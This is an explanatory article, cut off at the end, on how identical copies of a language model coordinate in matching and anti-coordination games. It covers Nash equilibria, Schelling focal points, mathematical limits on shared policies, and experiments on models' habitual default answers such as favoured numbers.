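# How copies of one AI model settle on an equilibrium, and who decides which

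## Coordination games, focal points and copies of a model

Equilibrium selection is how a group of players reaches one of several stable outcomes. Economists and philosophers have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in people, such as drivers choosing which side of the road to keep to or two friends choosing where to go after losing each other in a crowd. Language models are a new kind of player. A developer trains the model, and a deployer, which may be the same organisation, writes its instructions and often runs many copies at once. Each copy is a separate run of the model. All copies have the same weights, the numbers set during training, but each has its own input text and random sampling. Copies often have to act without consulting one another.

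Suppose two copies are working on one data-analysis job. One will save a file of results and the other will open it, but they can't message each other. The job succeeds if both use the same file name, and any name will do. Later, the same two copies each have a heavy computation to run, and two servers are idle. If both copies pick the same server, it runs out of memory and both computations fail, so they have to pick different ones. It doesn't matter which copy uses which server. Both tasks therefore have more than one equally good solution.

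### Five games

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives each player a number, the payoff, for every combination of strategies. For copies of a model, the payoff can represent success at the task the deployer set. A game with two players and two strategies each fits in a two-by-two table. The first player chooses a row and the second chooses a column, and each cell lists the first player's payoff and then the second's.

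The file-name task is a matching game, one that pays players for making the same choice:

| | results.csv | output.csv |
|---|---|---|
| results.csv | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| output.csv | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, state the condition formally. In slightly simplified notation, the choices s* form an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative sᵢ open to that player,

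uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ* stands for what everyone else does. Checking the table takes a moment. If both copies use results.csv, a copy that switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so that cell is an equilibrium. So is the cell where both use output.csv. The other two cells fail the test, since either copy could gain by switching. There is also a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, meaning that players choose with probabilities: if each copy tosses its own fair coin, the other gets ½ on average whichever name it uses, and has nothing to gain by changing. That equilibrium is stable, and it wastes half the attempts.

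The server task is an anti-coordination game, which pays players for making different choices:

| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Server B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game also has two pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises, and a mixed one, in which each flips a fair coin. But in each pure equilibrium the two players do different things, which is awkward for identical players. The number of pure equilibria also grows faster with the number of options than it does in a matching game. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that put the same questions to people and to 16 language models, counts n pure equilibria in a two-player matching game with n options and n(n − 1) in the anti-coordination version. Two players who must pick different servers out of five therefore have 20 pure equilibria, compared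 with 5 when they must pick the same file name out of five.

In the stag hunt, which goes back to an example of Rousseau's, hunters can pursue a stag together or catch rabbits separately. Shor (2005) gives these payoffs:

| | Stag | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| Rabbit | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has one equilibrium where both hunters hunt stag and another where both hunt rabbit. In the mixed equilibrium, each hunter hunts stag with probability 7/9.

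The battle of the sexes adds a conflict of interest. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), two people would like to have dinner together, but one prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's:

| | Luigi's | Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| Luigi's | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at either restaurant is a pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, each diner goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. The two usually miss each other, so each earns 2/3 on average, less than the 1 that the less favoured diner gets in either pure equilibrium. They would do better to choose the restaurant by a coin toss that both can see. This would be a correlated equilibrium, a stable pattern of play in which each player follows a signal from a common random source.

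Last comes chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The pure equilibria are the two cells in which exactly one driver swerves. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could go straight and get 7. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and earns about 4.7. Like the server task, chicken requires the players to act differently, but in chicken each player prefers to be the one who goes straight.

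### Why the definition leaves the outcome open

All five tables have two pure equilibria and a mixed one, and the definition of equilibrium does not rank them. A cell is a pure equilibrium if neither player would gain by leaving it while the other stays. More than one cell can meet this condition. A player could use the definition to choose between them only by knowing what the other player will do, which is uncertain.

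Aharon and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two agents who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 match, and each of these is an equilibrium. Ballestero and colleagues prove that a player who ignores the labels, and so would play the same way if the options were renamed, must choose every option with equal probability. Two such players match once in a hundred tries on average. No strategy guarantees better odds than that against every possible partner.

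Sometimes the payoffs give a reason to favour one equilibrium. In their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used two criteria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player does better in it than in the alternative. In Shor's stag hunt, this is the equilibrium where both hunt the stag, because each gets 10 instead of 7. Risk dominance is about which choice is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better against a partner equally likely to choose either. Hunting the stag then yields an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and hunting the rabbit yields ½ × 8 + ½ × 7 = 7.5, so the rabbit is risk-dominant. The stag is the better choice only if the chance that the partner also hunts it is above 7/9, or about 78%.

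The criteria for selecting an equilibrium can conflict, and with more players the risky option depends on more people. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) studies a version of the stag hunt for any number of players, in which the safe choice gives a fixed payoff and the risky choice gives a higher payoff the more players join in. A deployer faces something like this game when fifty copies of a model must each decide whether to put effort into a joint plan.

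Both criteria may describe real behaviour poorly. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a laboratory game in which one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant, yet only half the subjects chose the strategy that belonged to it. The criteria also do not select an equilibrium in the other four games above. The equilibria of the matching and server games are equally good and equally risky, and in chicken and the battle of the sexes, each game's equilibria are mirror images of each other.

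### Focal points, conventions and salience

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling studied the problem by sending a questionnaire to an informal sample of people, many of them students at Yale. He asked them to name heads or tails, with a prize if their partner named the same. He also asked where they would go to meet somebody in New York City, with no agreed place and no way to communicate, and then at what time of day.

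Heads got 36 votes and tails 6, so two respondents picked at random would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they had each tossed a coin. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling concluded that people look for an option that each can expect the other to expect. Such an option is now called a focal point, or Schelling point, and standing out for reasons other than payoff is called salience.

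A good meeting place has to be unique as well as conspicuous. Schelling also gave people maps and asked where they would go to find a partner who had the same map. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house would all have met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. Focal points also depend on who is playing. In an interview with the Richmond Fed, Schelling said Grand Central was a popular choice because most students in New England at the time attended single-sex colleges, and couples from different colleges would meet in New York. Respondents from another city might well have chosen somewhere else.

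Schelling found that focal points also helped players coordinate when their interests partly conflicted. If both players wanted to match but one earned more from heads and the other more from tails, the disadvantaged player often accepted the focal option, because neither would win the prize if they held out. Whoever can make an option stand out therefore has a good deal of influence over who gains more.

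The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work in 1969 to explain conventions, such as driving on the right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, everyone expects the others to conform, everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and everyone prefers full conformity so long as nearly all conform. These expectations and preferences keep the convention going. It is also arbitrary, because there must be an alternative regularity that people would have preferred to follow had nearly everyone else followed it. Finally, these conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

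One of Lewis's examples has the same form as the server task. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller would ring back. The rule worked because both parties knew which of them had placed the call. Two copies with identical instructions may have no such difference between them.

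Lewis's definition may not fit copies of a model, because it is doubtful that a copy has the layered expectations that common knowledge requires. Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that Lewis demanded too much self-understanding of people. Burge held that the arbitrariness of a convention lies in the situation, whatever the participants believe about it. On that looser view, copies that keep using one file name because earlier copies did so have a convention, even if it is unclear what they believe. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single person can also have conventions, which coordinate past and future selves. Copies fall between a single person and a group, since they are as alike as one person on different days but have no common memory unless the deployer provides one.

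In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden studied focal points in the laboratory and distinguished three ways an option can stand out. An option has primary salience if it comes to mind when nothing depends on the answer. For example, a copy writes output.csv because it would have written that anyway. An option has secondary salience if a player believes it has primary salience for the other player, as when a copy picks output.csv because the other copy would probably write it by default. An option has Schelling salience if a rule singles it out, such as taking the first name in alphabetical order, and it need not be anybody's default.

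They asked some people to name something and others to try to name the same thing as a partner. If the partnered group agrees more often, habit alone cannot explain the agreement. Ballestero and colleagues made the same comparison with language models. Asked for any positive number, the models answered 1 only 5.8% of the time, making it their fourth most common choice. When the task was to match another model, 1 made up 78.8% of the answers. This looks like Schelling salience, because a model that merely guessed the other's habit should have chosen the most common default, which was not 1. (Schelling's respondents had also favoured 1, though only two-fifths of them chose it.) The models' written reasoning referred to both secondary and Schelling salience, but this is weaker evidence than their choices, since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

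### What copies share, and who picks

Two copies of a model have much more in common than two Yale students in the 1950s, who shared a culture. The copies have the same weights, so the same input text gives the same probabilities for what comes next. They usually also have the same prompt, the instructions from the deployer.

Copies that start from the same prompt develop different contexts as they open different files or receive different replies. A copy's context is everything it has read and written so far in its run. Their random draws also differ, because a model normally samples its output from its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, every answer came from a fresh run with no memory of the others. Until their contexts diverge, copies draw independently from the same probability distribution, which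 is called a shared policy. Sharing a policy helps copies choose the same file name but makes it harder for them to choose different servers.

Aharon and colleagues note that a game has a unique focal point only under strong assumptions, including that all players rank the options by salience and break ties in the same way. Copies of one model come closer to meeting those assumptions than any two people could. Even models from the same family coordinated substantially better in that study than mixed groups did, because their answers varied less. Whether models are alike seems to matter more than whether they know it. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that they were playing an identical copy and others that they were playing another person. This changed the models' written reasoning about their partner a good deal but hardly changed their success rates.

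The developer may have decided what the results file is called months earlier, without intending to, if training left the model with a strong habit of writing output.csv. The deployer can override that habit by putting a name in the prompt, and can also solve the server problem there by telling one copy that it is worker 1 and the other that it is worker 2. If all the copies read a common message, such as a note in a project folder or a web page, its author may decide instead, and that person may not work for the deployer or have its interests in mind. Where copies can see what others have done, the first ones to act may set a precedent for the rest. Otherwise the outcome is left to chance, and two copies with no habit, role or message to guide them will choose the same server out of two half the time.

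## What one shared policy can and cannot achieve

A shared policy can put two copies on different servers at most half the time, however capable the model is. This limit and several others can be derived by arithmetic without running an experiment.

### Agreeing and differing by chance

Suppose the prompt offers K options and the model chooses them with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_K. Both copies choose option k with probability pₖ × pₖ. Adding this up over all the options gives the agreement rate, the probability that two independent answers to the same question are identical:

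agreement rate = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

If a model writes output.csv 90% of the time and results.csv the other 10%, so that p = (0.9, 0.1), two copies choose the same filename with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. This is lower than 90% because either copy may choose results.csv when the other doesn't.

Ballestero and colleagues define the agreement rate of two policies as the probability that they choose the same option. If one player has probabilities p and the other has q, this is p₁q₁ + … + p_Kq_K. In a two-player matching game where success pays 1, each player's expected payoff equals the agreement rate, and in the anti-coordination game it equals 1 minus the agreement rate. A policy that does better in one game therefore does worse in the other by the same amount. Copies of a deterministic model, which always gives the same answer to the same input, earn the highest possible payoff when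 they have to match and the lowest possible when they have to differ. Copies that share a policy agree least often when it is uniform, giving every option probability 1/K, and their agreement rate is then also 1/K. A player using the uniform policy differs from any partner with probability (K − 1)/K, whatever the partner does, and no strategy guarantees more.

For players who ignore labels, differing is much easier than matching. With ten options, two players who choose uniformly at random differ 90% of the time and match 10% of the time. In experiments, language models are better at matching than at differing, because their policies are far from uniform.

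Larger groups find both tasks harder. If five copies choose uniformly among ten options, the second avoids the first with probability 0.9, the third avoids both with probability 0.8, and so on. All five differ with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30%. Matching suffers as well, unless the policy is completely deterministic:

| Copies | All give the same answer, p = (0.9, 0.1) | All differ, ten equally likely options |
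|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 30% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.04% |

These are strict standards. In the last row, an average of nine copies out of ten still give the favourite answer, which is good enough for some jobs but not for one that fails if any copy looks for the wrong file.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, a study of teams of language-model agents that cannot communicate, state the general bounds. For N copies that share one policy over K options, with K at least as large as N,

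P(all differ) ≤ (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

P(all the same) = p₁ᴺ + p₂ᴺ + … + p_Kᴺ ≤ 1

The uniform policy reaches the first bound and a deterministic one reaches the second. Only the first bound is always below 1. In one task from Yuan and colleagues, two copies have to clear eight targets, and a target counts only if exactly one copy chooses it. The fastest team clears two targets at each of four steps. Two copies that share a policy choose different targets with probability at most 7/8 when eight are left, 5/6 when six are left, 3/4 when four are left and 1/2 when two are left. The product is about 0.27, so at best about one team in four finishes without a collision. The bound depends only on the numbers of copies and targets, so changing the model, the shared prompt or the temperature cannot raise it.

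The way out is to give the copies different policies, for instance by telling each one its role. Yuan and colleagues measure the difference between two policies by their total variation distance δ, which is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. Its complement, 1 − δ, is the overlap: for each option take the smaller of the two probabilities, then add these up. For two copies,

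P(differ) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)²/K

P(same) ≤ 1 − δ

Suppose worker 1 picks server A with probability 0.9 and worker 2 picks server B with probability 0.9. The overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so δ is 0.8. The two land on different servers 82% of the time, while the first bound allows up to 98%. But if they later have to choose the same option and keep these policies, they will succeed only 18% of the time. Two copies are certain to differ only if δ is 1 and certain to match only if δ is 0, so a team with both kinds of task needs roles that give the copies different probabilities on some decisions and have no effect on others.

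### Why labels and player numbers matter

The limits so far concern games where the players want the same thing. In a battle of the sexes they don't quite, and here a small calculation shows how much of the work the names do. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, illustrate their experiments on copies of one model with a game of this kind:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
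| B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses its own favourite with probability 3/5. Player 2 therefore goes to A with probability 2/5, so player 1 earns 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 on average by going to A and 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 by going to B. The game is symmetric, so player 2 also averages 1.2.

Two copies could do slightly better by following a common rule that refers only to the payoffs, such as "choose your favourite with probability r". They meet at A with probability r(1 − r) and at B with the same probability, so each earns (3 + 2) × r(1 − r) on average, which is largest at r = ½, where it equals 1.25. This isn't stable, because a player whose partner tosses a fair coin does better by always choosing its own favourite. If both do this, they never meet and earn nothing.

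If the rule can mention a label, both copies can pick the option called A. They then always meet, and player 1 earns 3 while player 2 earns 2. This rule is an equilibrium, and its average of 2.5 is twice what the best label-free rule achieves. But nothing in the payoffs favours A over B, and if somebody swaps the two names, the same rule gives player 2 the larger share. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the labels in their games for this sort of reason and recorded how far each score moved.

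Copies can also coordinate by player number. Sinishaw and colleagues ran the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so both could have followed the rule "go where player 1 would rather go". That rule also earns 2.5 on average, and it works even if each copy sees the options under different names. In the server task, a label alone doesn't help because both copies would follow it to the same machine, so they need player numbers too.

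According to Isoni and colleagues (2019), classical game theory cannot choose between the two pure equilibria here because of symmetry. *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2008) illustrates the idea with a game in which several players each choose one of four identical objects, and each wins $12 if they all choose the same one. Each player hires a different game theorist, who labels the objects A, B, C and D in a payoff table. Recommending A would not help the players coordinate, since another consultant may have given that label to a different object. Each consultant can only advise choosing each object with equal probability. Two players then match a quarter of the time, and four players match once in 64 tries.

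Suppose that one object pays x dollars instead of 12, so every consultant can identify it. Two players who both choose it earn x dollars each, while two who pick at random among the other three earn 12/3 = $4 each on average. The odd object is therefore the better recommendation whenever x is above 4, even though a match on any of the others would pay $12. Painting one object a different colour also makes it identifiable, without changing the payoffs. Painting two helps only if the players already agree on which colour comes first.

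Aharon and colleagues use a game's symmetries to sort its equilibria into classes, called orbits, whose members are equally salient. If exactly one orbit has a single member, the players can all find that equilibrium, even if they disagree about how salient the others are. If several orbits each have a single member, the players have to agree on which of those equilibria is most salient.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned this reasoning into a method for training agents to cooperate with agents from separate training runs at their first meeting. In their example, two players choose among ten levers and earn 1 point if they pull the same one, except that one lever is worth only 0.9. An agent that trains by playing with itself settles on one of the 1-point levers and always earns 1 in training. An agent from another run settles on a different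 one, so the two fail when they meet. If they can't rely on shared labels for the nine 1-point levers, choosing among them earns 1/9, or about 0.11, on average, so both should pull the 0.9 lever.

Other-play reaches that answer by maximising

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a relabelling drawn at random from those that leave the game unchanged. In practice, each agent sees its own random relabelling of the game in every training episode, so it cannot come to rely on names. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) treats the resulting behaviour as a distribution over policies: each agent picks a relabelling at random when an episode begins and then sticks to it. Hu and colleagues prove that if the game has no labels and every designer uses other-play, no designer gains by switching to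 another method, and that no other such arrangement pays more. One drawback is that somebody has to list the symmetries in advance. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which applies the method to a cooking game, notes that they change with the layout of the kitchen.

Copies of a language model, however, normally read the same labels and have the same habits about them, so they can both pull the first 1-point lever and earn the full point. How far they should rely on this habit depends on how strong it is. If each copy pulls its favourite 1-point lever with probability 0.9, they agree at most 82% of the time, so they would do better with the 0.9-point lever. That lever is also the better choice for copies that see the levers under different names, and probably for a copy whose partner is another model.

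Experience can also break a symmetry. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies players with identical preferences who face the same coordination game repeatedly. At first, neither player knows how the other will choose, which limits how well they can coordinate. Once they coordinate by luck, they can use that success as a precedent.

### Reasoning about an identical partner

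A copy that knows it is playing its double might skip all of this and argue directly from the likeness. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed such an argument in the 1980s under the name of superrationality. Its main application is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
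|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Hofstadter's superrational players assume that they will all reach the same answer to the same problem. That leaves only two outcomes, 3 each or 1 each, so they cooperate. Abram Demski notes in an Alignment Forum entry on superrationality that Hofstadter never published a full theory. From Hofstadter's examples, Demski takes the principle that a player in a symmetrical game should reason as if they controlled the other player's policy too.

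Superrational players do not always act alike. In a puzzle from 1983, reprinted in Hofstadter (1985), an oil trillionaire writes to twenty people and offers a fortune to whoever replies by telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. If identical reasoning leads them all to send, or all not to, nobody wins. The superrational answer is for each to send with probability 1/20. Exactly one telegram then arrives with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, which is the highest chance that twenty copies with one policy can achieve.

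Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it brings about, reject the argument for cooperating. They say that because my double and I are alike, my choice is good evidence of my double's but does not influence it. Defecting therefore gets me more either way: 5 instead of 3 if my double cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if my double defects. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a sure thousand dollars but gets a million only if a predictor foresaw that the player would leave the thousand behind. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the dispute over that problem is the same as this one, since a double is in effect a very good predictor.

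Leslie (1991) replies that an agent can get things done through an exact double. In Leslie's example, the universe has two exactly matching halves, so if I throw a stone in my half, my double throws one in the other. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and grants that it isn't real causation, but holds that it is "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done". *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* (2022) argues that the causal theorists are right about a game played once and their opponents are right about one repeated indefinitely.

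Leslie's picture fits two copies with the same prompt if both always give their most probable answer, but it fits less well if they sample at random. If the policy gives one option a probability of 90% and the other 10%, a copy that draws the rare option still has a partner that takes the common one 90% of the time. So a copy's reasoning could at most settle the policy for both, and not what its partner draws. The causal objection doesn't apply to the deployer, who writes both prompts and so causes both choices. A causal decision theorist who deployed the copies and wanted both to do well would tell them to cooperate.

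None of this determines which file name the copies should use. Two superrational copies know they should both choose the same name, but they still need something to make one name stand out.

### When the best common policy is an equilibrium

The dispute matters much less when all players receive the same payoff. The best shared policy is then also a Nash equilibrium, so a copy that considers only its own choice has no reason to abandon it. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, used such properties of common-interest games to study voters who want the same result but have different information. McLennan showed that when honest voting serves the group well, strategic voters also have an equilibrium that serves it well.

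Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger version in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. The shared policy need only be locally optimal, meaning that no small change made by all the players at once would improve it. If such a policy were not a Nash equilibrium, one copy could raise the common payoff by switching alone to some action a. Now suppose every copy shifts a tiny probability ε towards a. With N copies, the chance that exactly one acts differently as a result is roughly Nε, and the chance that two or more do is of order ε². For small enough ε, the gain from the first case outweighs any loss from the second, so the shift improves the policy, which contradicts the assumption that it was locally optimal.

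An equilibrium of this kind can still be a poor outcome. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. The best shared policy is for each taxi to choose a group by tossing a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi instead always serves the passengers going home, the average stays at 1.5 because the other still tosses its coin. The average reaches 2 only if the second taxi also switches to always serving the passengers going to work. A deployer who tests new instructions on one copy at a time could therefore miss a large improvement.

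Robots that share one policy sometimes do better by not dividing the work. In another of their examples, ten robots get a reward of 1 if all of them choose action a, and slightly more if exactly one chooses b while the other nine choose c. With one shared policy, the best attempt at the second plan has each robot choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, which succeeds with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The second plan's reward would have to be about 2.6 times the first's to make it worth trying.

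Emmons and colleagues also show that, except in certain degenerate games, a shared policy that randomises is unstable if several players can change at once. In the taxi game, once one taxi becomes more likely to choose home, the other has a reason to prefer work. In games with randomly generated payoffs, the best shared policy was unstable in this way in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the numbers of players and actions.

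The result fails in the prisoner's dilemma because the copies have separate payoffs. If both cooperate with probability c, each earns 1 + 3c − c² on average, which is highest at c = 1, so the best common policy is always to cooperate. But a copy that defects alone raises its own payoff from 3 to 5 and lowers its partner's from 3 to 0. The proof doesn't apply here because it relies on any change that benefits the copy making it also benefiting everyone else.

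A deployer who owns both copies can avoid this problem by scoring each copy on their combined total. Each copy then scores 6 if both cooperate and 5 if only one defects, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, provided the copies actually pursue the total. This doesn't help when the copies work for rival firms, because they have no shared total to pursue.

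## How training gives copies a common default answer

The payoffs of the file-name task don't favour any name, yet two copies of a model often write the same one even when they have no reason to try to match. To measure how often such matches happen, Ballestero and colleagues put twelve open questions to 301 people in the United States and 16 language models in November 2025. The questions asked for any city in the world, any colour, any flower, any positive number and so on. They didn't list options, because language models tend to favour the first option in a list.

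The experiment had three arms. In the picking arm, participants could give any valid answer. In the matching arm, they earned a reward only if they gave the same answer as another participant of the same kind, person or model. In the third arm, they were rewarded for giving different answers. People could earn an extra dollar, while the models were told only that there would be a reward. Each model answered each question 50 times in each arm, each time in a fresh run, so any two of its answers show how two copies would have answered.

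| Chance that two answers agree | Picking | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% |
| Two copies, average of 16 models | 58% | 72% |
| Two different models, average | 36% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 37% | 74% |

Copies with no reason to agree still agreed nearly twice as often as people who were trying to agree. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, since two people are much less alike than two copies. Pairs of different models are a fairer comparison, and they also agreed more often than pairs of people in both arms.

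The models differed widely around this average. Gemma 3 27B averaged fewer than two different answers per question over 50 runs, so an instruction to match could hardly raise its agreement rate. DeepSeek-70B's answers varied much more when it picked freely, and its agreement rate doubled when matching was rewarded.

Claude 4 Sonnet and two of the other models did worse when they were trying to match. Deliberation may have moved some copies off a default they already shared without moving them all to the same new answer. The 16 models' pooled answers to one question show how this can happen. When asked for any professional athlete, they named LeBron James 68% of the time. When they had to match, his share fell to 37% and Lionel Messi's rose to 34%. Two answers drawn at random from the pool would agree about 49% of the time when the models were simply picking, but only 29% when they were trying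 to match.

### Shared bias or coordination?

An obvious objection is that none of this is coordination. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, gave 75 short prompts to five reasoning models from different companies and told them to match one another. All five answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Across all the prompts, two models agreed about 43% of the time. One commenter raised the objection, writing that "it looks like shared bias, not mutual reasoning", since models that have learned the same common patterns will repeat them whether or not they think about each other.

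The author replied with an extract from Claude's reasoning in which Claude set out to find a "Schelling point answer", a phrase that was not in the prompt. But the author agreed that the experiment needed a baseline in which the models answered the same prompts without being told about any scoring.

The picking arm is that baseline. When copies were rewarded for matching, agreement between them rose by 14 percentage points, and the most common answer to some questions changed. The number 1 went from a rare answer to the usual one, mostly replacing 7 and 42, which together fell from 70% of answers to 19%. Tokyo was the most common city in the picking arm, at 45%. In the matching arm it fell to 8% and Paris led with 53%, a change that a shared bias towards Tokyo cannot explain.

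Ballestero and colleagues point out a flaw in the baseline. The matching prompt told the models to think thoroughly before answering and the picking prompt did not, so the extra thinking might have caused the change. They repeated the picking arm with that instruction added, using the 14 models that were still available, and agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. The same 14 models averaged 73% in the matching arm, so the reward for matching seems to have raised agreement by about 28 percentage points, more than the original comparison suggested.

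The objection is still partly right. On either baseline, well over half of the agreement in the matching arm existed before the models had any reason to match. Pairs of models that agreed more in the picking arm also tended to agree more in the matching arm.

The models' written reasoning is a limited guide to whether their copies will agree. Ballestero and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort each piece of reasoning by the strategy it expressed. The share that considered what the other player would choose, or looked for a focal point, was 68 points higher in the matching arm than in the picking arm, a far larger difference than in the answers. So models often wrote out the right argument without agreeing any more than they did in the picking arm. GPT-4o wrote almost no reasoning in either arm, but its agreement rate still rose from 54% to 74%, so its copies could converge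 on the same answers without writing out why.

Training supplies the answer whether copies choose it out of habit or from a shared sense of what stands out, so which account is right matters less than it might seem for the question of who picks the equilibrium. The prompt mentioned neither Paris nor the number 1. A copy that reasons its way to Paris draws on what it learned in training about which cities are famous, and the other copy draws on the same knowledge.

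### Where the default comes from

Developers usually first train a language model to continue ordinary text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow requests and hold a conversation, a stage known as instruction tuning. If the common default came simply from that ordinary text, base models should have it too.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compared 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on requests for a random whole number between 1 and N, with N ranging from 5 to 100. To avoid sampling error, Ansari computed the probability each model gave to every number in the range instead of collecting answers. Ansari then measured each distribution's total variation distance from a uniform distribution, where a score close to 1 means that a single number gets nearly all the probability.

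All 15 models chose less uniformly after tuning. When choosing from 1 to 30, the base version of gemma-3-4b scored 0.135 and the tuned version 0.966, where a higher score means less uniform. The tuned version gave the number 17 a probability of 1.000 when its reply began with "Answer:", so two copies would always agree. Two copies choosing uniformly would agree once in 30 tries. The base models needed two worked examples before they would answer, so the conditions weren't identical, but Ansari fixed the start of the tuned models' replies to make them as similar as possible.

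Tuning changes many models in some of the same ways. Base models already return the two ends of the range less often than other numbers, and tuned models almost never return them. Tuned models also avoid multiples of ten, which base models return about as often as other numbers. But tuning does not give every model the same favourite. The probability of 17 rose in ten of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models and fell in the other five, and for ranges above 10, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tests on tuned models.

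Different models do converge when the range is small. When the range was 1 to 10, 7 was the most common choice in 28 of 33 tests. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found the same with a larger set of models, where 38 of 43 versions returned 7 more often than any other number. This pattern fits the gap between copies and mixed pairs in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, because different models share only the more general tendencies, while copies also share every quirk from tuning.

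A default can be strong enough to override a direct request for randomness. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model, asked for a uniform random number from 1 to 100, answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. Asked for a coin flip, it answered heads 85% of the time. Two copies of it would therefore match on the coin flip about as often as Schelling's respondents, who were trying to match.

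Copies still tend to converge when their favourite answer is ruled out, which can help or hurt depending on the task. When told not to pick 42, the model answered 37 in just over half the calls. The favourites of five other model families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Copies from two families with different favourites would mostly fail to match on a number between 1 and 100 if they relied on habit alone, although copies within each family would do well.

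Developers probably don't set out to make a model say 17 when asked for a number. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) searched three related Qwen3 models for the parts that affect such choices. They leave open how the preference arises in training, but they found that a small change can redirect it. When Qwen3-4B was asked for a number between 1 and 40, switching off one neuron raised the share of 17s among its answers from 2% to 77%. Further training changes many neurons at once, so it could plausibly shift a default that nobody was monitoring.

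Numbers are convenient to study because every answer in the range is equally valid. Huang and Liu cite other studies that found systematic preferences in models' choices of tools and programming languages. Those preferences are closer to what deployers care about but harder to interpret, since one tool may be better than another.

### Position and label

Copies often have to choose from a list, such as idle servers, open tickets or files in a folder. An option's position and label can then also influence the choice. Satla and Nagaraj separated these two influences by offering models four labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, in changing orders. They told the models that the labels carried no meaning and that any choice was fine.

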